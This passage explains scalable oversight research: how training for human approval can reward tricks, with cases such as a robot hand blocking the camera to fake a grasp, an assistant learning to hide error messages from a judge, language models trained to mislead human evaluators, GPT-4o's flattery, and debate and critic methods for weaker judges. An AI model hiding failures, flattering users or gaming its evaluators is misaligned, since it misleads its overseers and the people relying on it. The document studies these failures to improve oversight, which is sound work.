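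This requires someone to already suspect the wrong criterion. Random checks can reveal mistakes that nobody suspected, but they easily miss rare ones. If a serious flaw affects 1% of pairs, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of including no affected pairs.

Verified answers can also show how to correct a bias. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a score difference of 1, so the designer can subtract 1 from the longer answer's score whenever a pair differs in length by a similar amount. The remaining difference is a better estimate of how she compares the answers' content.

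Subtraction doesn't help if the judge can't see the difference that matters. If a judge never notices that booking software can charge a customer twice, their answers contain no direct information about double charging. Verified answers can teach the reward model about this flaw, but then the information comes from whoever verified them. The designer needs enough verified answers for the reward model to recognise the flaw in new programs, which may take far more than ten.

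People also tend to verify the pairs that are easiest to check, such as short programs or experiments that take a day. A judge's success on those pairs is weaker evidence that the judge can rank programs too long for anyone to check, or ideas that take a hundred hours to try.

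## What happens when a machine is trained for a fallible judge's approval?

Checking a judge against verified answers shows how well she ranks the attempts a machine makes when she is tested. Training makes the machine produce more of the kinds of attempts she prefers, including those she prefers by mistake. Her accuracy can therefore fall even if she remains just as careful.

Suppose a machine gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them good. A judge looks at each answer by itself and approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. She approves 90 good answers and 45 bad ones, so two thirds of the answers she approves are good. Now suppose training makes the bad answers more convincing, and she approves 30% of them. She still approves 90 good answers, but also 270 bad ones, so a quarter of the answers she approves are good.

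Meanwhile, her overall approval rate has risen from 13.5% to 36%. This looks like progress because real progress could have produced the same rise, as the last column shows.

| | Before training | Bad answers become more convincing | More answers become good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are good | 10% | 10% | 36.5% |
| Bad answers she approves | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| All answers she approves | 13.5% | 36% | 36% |
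| Good answers among those she approves | 67% | 25% | 91% |

A designer who knows only the approval rate can't tell the last two columns apart.

Asking the judge to compare answers doesn't solve this. Suppose she sees one good answer and one bad one, picks the one she would approve, and chooses at random if she would approve both or neither. If she approves a share g of good answers and a share b of bad ones, her ranking accuracy on such pairs is ½ + (g − b)/2. It falls from 92.5% to 80% as the bad answers become more convincing. But when nine answers in ten are bad, 81% of random pairs contain two bad answers. She tends to prefer the more convincing answer in those pairs, so the machine learns to be convincing.

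### How a rare mistake becomes common

The mistake can be rare at first. Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses a trick that the judge always approves, and she approves half of all other answers. A random check of her verdicts will probably miss the trick.

Suppose also that each round of training weights each kind of answer by how often she approves it. The odds that an answer uses the trick then double each round. After ten rounds, 9% of answers use it, after 14 rounds 62%, and after 20 rounds 99%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also make highly scored behaviour more common. The trick can spread this way without the machine having any idea of the judge or wish to mislead her.

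Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, don't spread like this, because they don't favour any kind of answer.

### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the project that taught Hopper to flip, also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while judges watched on video. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

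The judges knew what grasping is and could easily have picked up such an object themselves, but they misjudged the attempts because a flat video shows little depth. Positioning a hand is presumably also much easier than closing it around something, so trial and error would find the false grasp first.

The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. This case shows that people can be fooled this way, and that the right remedy may be to give the judge a better view rather than to find a more skilled judge. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the hand fooled people or how much the lines helped.

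### Judges who see only part of what happened

Many judges see less than that. People who rate ChatGPT's answers, for example, usually haven't read the web pages it drew on. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does when a judge has to guess part of what happened.

They give each trajectory two values. G is its true value, and G_obs is the value the judge expects it to have, given what she can see and what she believes about the rest. She can be wrong in two directions:

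overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives Ē⁺ for overestimation and Ē⁻ for underestimation. Lang and colleagues then compare the policy that looks best to the judge with the policy that is really best, and define two ways in which the first can go wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the judge overestimates it more than she overestimates the really best policy, and it looks better to her.
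- *Overjustification*: she underestimates it less than she underestimates the really best policy, but it achieves less.

In their main example, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics chip. The assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages. The judge sees only a log of the work. The values below are illustrative.

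| What happens with CUDA | What the log says about it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | A success message | 10 |
| It fails and the assistant shows the error | An error message | −4 |
| It fails and the assistant hides the error | Nothing | −8 |
| The assistant doesn't try | Nothing | 0 |

1. Suppose the installation works half the time. Showing errors is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4), or 3 on average. Hiding them is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8), or 1. Not trying is worth 0, so the assistant should try and show any error.
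2. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the judge has to guess why. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. She then values the silent log at −0.8.
3. To her, hiding errors therefore looks worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−0.8), or 4.6, which is more than the 3 for showing them.
4. She ranks silent logs above error messages, and training produces an assistant that hides its errors.

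This is deceptive inflation. The judge overestimates each hidden failure by 7.2. Averaged over all attempts, the overestimate is 3.6, which is the gap between how good the policy looks (4.6) and how good it is (1).

Her guess may have been sensible at the start of training, when a silent log usually meant that the assistant hadn't tried. Training then made hidden failures common, and her guess became wrong. If she thought that more than half of silent logs concealed a failure, she would value them below −4, and the assistant would no longer gain by hiding errors. In simulations of this example, the assistant changed its behaviour at exactly the point Lang and colleagues had calculated.

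A judge can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a mathematics package, and a successful installation prints nothing by default. If the judge takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, training produces an assistant that prints a long report she would rather not read. Wasting her time to prove that it did the work is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of the two problems must occur whenever training picks a policy that looks better than the really best one but is worse, provided that the same events always look the same to the judge. Write J for how good a policy is on average and J_obs for how good it looks. By the definitions above,

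J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻.

If a policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, then its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must also be higher. So the judge either overestimates it more or underestimates it less than she does the best policy.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons from a judge who applies the Bradley-Terry formula to what she believes happened. Lang and colleagues think real judges could cause problems at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the chosen policy will be than the best one, and the difference may be slight. If the best-looking policy is also the best, the theorem doesn't apply.

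### Learning from what the judge believed

A program that is given a judge's beliefs can sometimes correct for her poor view. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated judges in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. A program given the judge's beliefs found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. But in the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the judge minds that setting when the installation succeeds.

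*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea further. If someone approves of the robot hand because she mistakenly believes it has grasped the ball, a program should infer that she values grasping, not a hand in front of a ball, so that her approval still provides correct information about her goal.

They represent a belief as a list of features that the judge thinks an attempt has. One of their examples concerns code that may contain a security hole. Suppose a judge gives 2 points to all working code in which she sees no hole, even if she missed one. A program can't infer from these scores what she thinks of holes, because she has never scored code that she believed had one, so even a goal that rewards holes would fit her scores.

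Now suppose she gives −8 points to similar code in which she does notice a hole. The program can infer that a hole she notices lowers her score by 10 points, and subtract 10 from her score for the code where she missed one. She only has to notice enough holes for the program to work out how much she minds them.

This requires the program to know what she believed about each piece of code and which pieces really contain holes. Finding the holes may be as hard as the original task. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly. They proved that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and her answers still determine the goal. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models, but call this proposal preliminary. If the judge never notices a certain kind of hole, her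 answers also give the method no information about it.

### Convincing wrong answers from language models

Simulated judges have whatever beliefs the researchers give them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training for approval affected real people's judgement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training in language models.

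For the first task, a model read a question about a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right.

For the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a prepared set, which averaged 34 tests.

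Wen and colleagues trained the models with automated rewards rather than feedback from the study's participants. For the questions, they trained one model with a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another with one fitted to visitors' preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the set. This imitated the students, who had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

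| | Questions, earlier judgements | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. In the Chatbot Arena version, the model chose the right answer about 52% of the time before training and 50% after, both close to chance.

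The last row of the table covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The judges didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the first column, their verdicts ended up wrong more than half the time, partly because the scoring counted "unsure" as a rejection.

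Wen and colleagues examined individual outputs from before and after training. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into supporting the other, which judges noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked more relevant. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all the tests the students wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the prepared tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for judges to find the mistake.

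When the researchers instead rewarded models for actually being correct, the models were correct more often and judges approved far fewer of their wrong outputs. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Did the training ever have a chance to teach the truth?

The study has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected its code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage. These models couldn't check an answer against the text and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded. The model in training was usually given only the opening of the passage, cut off after 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it found that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to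 answer the question, so the model usually couldn't find the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with rewards based on Chatbot Arena, this time with full passages for both models, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't retrain the models for the other two cases. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short, and that a limit on length may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read programs.

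Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out on purpose, because a real judge with little time can't check a long text either. That is true of some judges, but the original paper presents its method as standard practice and doesn't mention cutting the text. A company that wanted correct answers would be very unlikely to hide the text from both the model and its grader.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. But the judges still approved wrong answers much more often after the model was trained, even though they had the full passage. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the study. Their corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody tested whether its wrong answers had also become more convincing. A model can become both more accurate and more persuasive, so a judge might approve more right answers and also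 miss a larger share of the remaining wrong ones.

The two studies suggest that training for approval can improve accuracy if the model can produce correct answers and these earn more approval than answers that only sound correct. If the reward can't distinguish the two, training can improve only persuasiveness. The original judges were also weak, getting more than 40% of the questions wrong before the model was trained for approval, and judges with more time might have been harder to mislead.

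### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and had to start withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so the ratings probably contributed but haven't been shown to be the only cause.

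OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials typically record ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered it the biggest mistake in the episode.

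Whether the users judged wrongly depends on what the model is meant to do. If it is meant to please people at that moment, they are the best judges of whether it does. But OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage flattery, and a person who asks whether to quit her job presumably wants good advice. She rates the reply before she knows how the advice will turn out. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

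### When fresh comparisons help

The usual reply to all these cases is that the judge can keep comparing new behaviours throughout training and mark down a trick as soon as it appears. Christiano and colleagues' experiment with Pong supports this, because the endless volleys appeared when the researchers stopped asking for comparisons.

Fresh comparisons work well when the reward model predicts the judge's preferences wrongly, as in Pong. With the robot hand, the judge herself was mistaken, and more comparisons of the same video would only have reinforced the false grasp. She needed the white lines to see the depth. So fresh comparisons work when the judge can recognise the fault and the clips or answers she compares make it visible.

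The judge also has to see the right attempts. Christiano and colleagues' program had people compare pairs of attempts on which its reward models disagreed. With this method, the judge may never see a trick that all the models overrate. A designer can guard against this by also showing her some random attempts and some with the highest predicted reward.

She can stop the trick from spreading without catching it every time, as long as she approves it less often than the honest alternative. In the earlier example, she approved half of the ordinary answers. If she catches the trick 60% of the time and approves it the other 40%, its odds shrink by a fifth each round and it dies out. If she catches it only 40% of the time, its odds grow by a fifth each round, and it takes over after about 50 rounds instead of 14.

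But tricks come in different versions. Suppose ten versions are equally common, and the judge always catches nine of them but never the tenth. In a test before training, she catches 90% of the tricks. During training, the tenth version still doubles its odds every round and takes over only about three rounds later than before.

The trial before the GPT-4o release was already a fresh check of the finished model. The users in it liked the model, so asking more people like them the same question would probably have given the same answer. Asking about flattery might have worked better, since most people can recognise it when they look for it. The testers' vague unease was useful because they were looking for something other than whether they liked the reply.

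Designers can also plant faults and check whether a judge or a program finds them, but one that passes this test may still miss faults that arise from training for approval. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs that its output is wrong. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained for approval.

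## Can assistance make an unable judge reliable?

The white lines helped the judges of the robot hand because their only difficulty was seeing depth. Someone who can't program needs more than a better view to compare two versions of a booking system. An assistant could tell her that one version can charge a customer twice, and explain how to trigger the fault. She wouldn't have found it herself, but she can check the claim by booking the last seat in two browser windows at once and looking at the charges.

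In most proposals for helping a judge, a judgement that is too hard for her is broken into parts she can handle, and an AI system does the rest. This approach assumes that evaluating the help is simpler than evaluating the original task, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

### Sandwiching

Researchers who want to find out whether such help works need tasks that the judge can't do but someone else can check. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts check the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice,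 although it has learned from both good research and online nonsense. Clinicians then assess the advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early, simplified version at the AI company Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exams that go up to professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. This second group had five minutes per question, although reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes.

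| Share of questions right | Exams | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from the model closed 55% of the gap between one person and the experts on the exams, and 63% on the stories. People with the model also beat the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. Some asked it about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, so its earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Others asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

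The participants chose answers instead of ranking pairs. But if someone's preferences fit a single order and she picks the right answer from four options 75% of the time, she would prefer it to any given wrong option at least 75% of the time.

The experiment was small, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a system on problems that nobody has solved couldn't learn this way. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five people in each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts.

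More worryingly, the model's help raised participants' confidence on the exams by 26 points, from 54% to 80%, but raised the average participant's accuracy by only 18 points. On 84 exam questions, the group's combined answer had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of these answers were right. If a designer trained a system only on the answers that assisted judges felt surest of, almost a fifth of those answers would still be wrong.

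### Critics that find flaws and invent them

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique summaries. People read a summary of part of a text and listed its flaws, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. The critiques helped a lot, but people who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

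The writers of these summaries also checked every criticism that people submitted. They judged 73% valid when people had worked alone and 71% when people had help. Help hardly changed the share that were invalid, but people submitted more criticisms of both kinds. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT to critique computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The team paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then compared CriticGPT with human reviewers who had typically used Python for five years and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs.

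CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. In one published example, it reports two faults in a short encryption program, and McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of them isn't real. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or added to them were more thorough than reviewers working alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. Thoroughness conflicts with avoiding false reports, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to contain both the real bug and an imaginary one.

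An invented fault does less harm if the judge can recognise it. Suppose a critic reports a serious fault in 80% of faulty programs and 30% of sound ones. A judge who believes every report, and picks at random when the critic faults both programs or neither, will prefer a sound program to a faulty one 75% of the time. If she instead dismisses two thirds of the invented faults and none of the real ones, only 10% of sound programs still look faulty to her, and her accuracy rises to 85%.

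The critic also found problems that people had overlooked in ChatGPT's real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that a first judge had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second judge agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second judges lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

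### Do critiques help people rank?

Someone who finds more flaws doesn't necessarily rank better, since she may find them in both attempts or give too much weight to small ones. Both OpenAI teams tested ranking directly, with disappointing results.

Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques brought one person's comparisons closer to the combined choices of five people who had no help. Critiques written by people did, but those written by the model produced only a small improvement that could have been chance, so the researchers switched to counting flaws. Using the five people's choices as the standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because if a critique showed someone a flaw that all five had missed, her better choice would have counted as a mistake.

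McAleese and colleagues used a stricter standard. They took difficult programming contest problems and paired a program that passed all the tests with one that failed. People had 20 minutes to pick the working program and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their choices.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT could seldom solve these problems, so the researchers had to generate many attempts to get a working program, but the critic had only one try at each program and couldn't find the bugs. A critique that misses the bug doesn't help the judge. They tested only an early version of their critic, and later versions may do better.

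Saunders and colleagues found that as models got larger, the flaws in their summaries became harder to find, but the models' ability to point out those flaws grew faster. However, even the largest models seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, so a judge would not learn about those flaws from the critiques.

### Two advocates and a judge

In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who decides which answer is right. If one side hides a weakness, the other can win by exposing it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser.

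*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In studies by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, the judge had to answer questions about a QuALITY story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debate could beat consultancy because the debaters showed the judge evidence from the story. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so some of the benefit came from access to evidence rather than from judging it better. Two studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

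Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, wrote a reply agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons. Each could then respond to the other, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and produce the right grid. Automatic checks determined which solutions were correct.

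They scored the judges by macro-F1, which doesn't reward a judge for approving everything. For wrong solutions, for example,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

where a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a miss is one that it approves, and a false alarm is a right solution that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this number and the matching one for right solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

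| Task | Debaters | Judge | Tasks the judge can solve itself | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

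In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a system learns from whatever the judge approves. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions.

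Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, because the model summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. Qwen3-4B also checked less when there was a critic.

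Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and the later exchanges changed very few verdicts. If that holds elsewhere, a designer could skip the debate and give the judge one independent critique. In the programming tests, a second adviser wasn't an adequate substitute for the critic, so the benefit didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one holds. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a system on the verdicts.

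The judges were models, so the study doesn't show how much debate would help people. It does show that a critique can make up for something a weaker judge lacks, even when the judge can see the whole solution. But these judges could solve between an eighth and two thirds of the tasks themselves, whereas a layperson who can't read code may have no way to check a critic's objection unless she can run the program. The two conditions are still useful for human judges, because a designer can measure both on problems with known answers before relying on the judges' verdicts.

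### When the assistant is persuasive

A judge who can't check an argument may still find it convincing. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study accepted false claims because the model sounded confident and they knew too little about the subject to object. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which simple explanations from an AI system made people trust it too much and hurt the joint performance of the person and the system. People also did worse if they saw the system's answer before trying the problem themselves.

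An adviser with no opponent is the kind of help most likely to mislead a judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, judges who heard only the proposer's defence were more likely to approve its solution, whether or not it was right. Training can make this worse, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval became more convincing when they were wrong.

Debate gives the judge a reply to every argument, but the outcome depends on how persuasive each side is. Suppose two equally skilled debaters argue before a judge who sides with the right answer 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the right answer has a lead of 1. If both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount, the lead stays at 1. If the debater on the wrong side gains an advantage of 1, the judge is right half the time, and if the advantage is 2, she is right only 27% of the time.

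Greater persuasive skill isn't always harmful. McAleese and colleagues note that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges of debates about QuALITY stories were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The skill must have helped the right side more, perhaps because the story contained better evidence for it. It is less clear that the right side has this advantage when there is no text to quote and the judge can't follow the technical argument.

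A stronger assistant may find more real flaws, but its mistakes may also be more convincing, so testing a judge with a weak assistant doesn't show how she will do with a stronger one. She should be better protected from those mistakes when the assistant's claims lead to something she can check herself, such as a quotation or a charge that appears twice.

### Parts that still need judgement

Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't help much if nobody can check the parts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise this objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about plans to have AI systems research how to make later AI systems safe. People would have to judge from this research whether the next system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal.

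One part of that judgement might be how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. Even if the experiment ran perfectly and every number in the report is right, someone still has to decide how relevant it is, and experts can disagree about this with no test to settle it. Someone who gives the experiment too much weight can reach the wrong verdict even after checking everything they could.

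In reply to their own objection, Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting up a judgement is still useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

Even when each part of an attempt is easier to judge than the whole, combining verdicts on the parts can give a worse ranking than judging the whole, because small mistakes add up. Suppose two programs have 20 parts each and are equally good except that one part of the second program is faulty. A judge is right about each part 95% of the time, makes independent mistakes, and prefers the program in which she thinks fewer parts are faulty, tossing a coin to break ties. She will rank the programs correctly 74% of the time. If she could already rank whole programs correctly 80% of the time, splitting them up would make her worse. With five parts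 instead of 20, she would be right 88% of the time, and splitting would help.

The judge can avoid some of these mistakes by looking only at the parts that differ. If 19 parts are identical in both programs, she can ignore them and is back to 95%. This is easy with two versions of the same program but not with two programs that solve the problem in different ways.

Bowkis and colleagues' second objection is that mistakes aren't independent. Copies of one AI model share the same training and therefore many blind spots, so their critiques and studies can repeat the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases too, and separate studies often rely on the same method or assumption.

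An error shared by several studies can greatly weaken their combined verdict. Suppose a system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten studies test it, and each has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. All ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the system is safe, so the odds become 1,024 to 1. But if there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes all of them reassuring whether or not the system is safe, the odds are only about 2 to 1.

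| | Chance that the system is unsafe after ten reassuring studies |
|---|---|
| Independent studies | 0.1% |
| A 10% chance of a shared false assumption | 34% |

In the second case, a judge who treats the studies as independent will be far too confident, even if she understands each one correctly. Reading more studies of the same kind won't help her, and a critic that also assumes independence won't point out the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for helping judges, including debate, have no satisfactory way of combining uncertain and related evidence. This objection has less force when a single check settles the question, as when a customer's card shows two charges for one seat.

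### Judging easy tasks and hoping for the best on hard ones

In another approach, people judge attempts at easy tasks only, and a reward model trained on their judgements scores attempts at harder ones. This works if the same qualities make a solution good on both easy and hard tasks.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from the three easiest levels, including labels for whether each step was correct. A vote among many solutions to each problem was more accurate when weighted by the reward models' scores than when every solution counted equally. The weighting helped more on the two hardest levels, which the reward models had not been trained on.

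The approach also worked to some extent in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a model and its evaluator only on introductory problems. The larger of their two models fully solved 3.3% of the interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when the evaluator chose the best of 16 attempts. On the competition problems, which were the hardest, the number solved rose from none to 3 out of 100.

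The results were less impressive when Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train a system further. Their best small model solved 34.0% of all the mathematics problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement came from the easier problems.

| | Easier problems | Harder problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
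| After it, with scores from the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The gain on the harder problems was about three more solutions out of some 270. With a different set of training solutions, the success rate on these problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. With another training algorithm, practising on hard problems using the reward model's scores lowered it from 14.9% to 10.7%. So the evaluator was clearly useful for choosing among attempts at hard problems, but the evidence that it can teach a system to solve them is much weaker. The models were small and from 2024, so their low success rates don't reflect what current systems can do.

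Bowkis and colleagues (2026) still treat this kind of generalisation as an unsolved problem for tasks that people judge badly. They don't accept a model's success at writing as evidence of it, because people can judge writing fairly well and their feedback may have taught the model directly. Sun and colleagues could measure how well their evaluator transferred because the harder mathematics problems had known answers. When a task has no known answers, a designer has to predict the transfer instead. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising such predictions on tasks that only experts can judge, or on finished research projects whose results the model hasn't seen.
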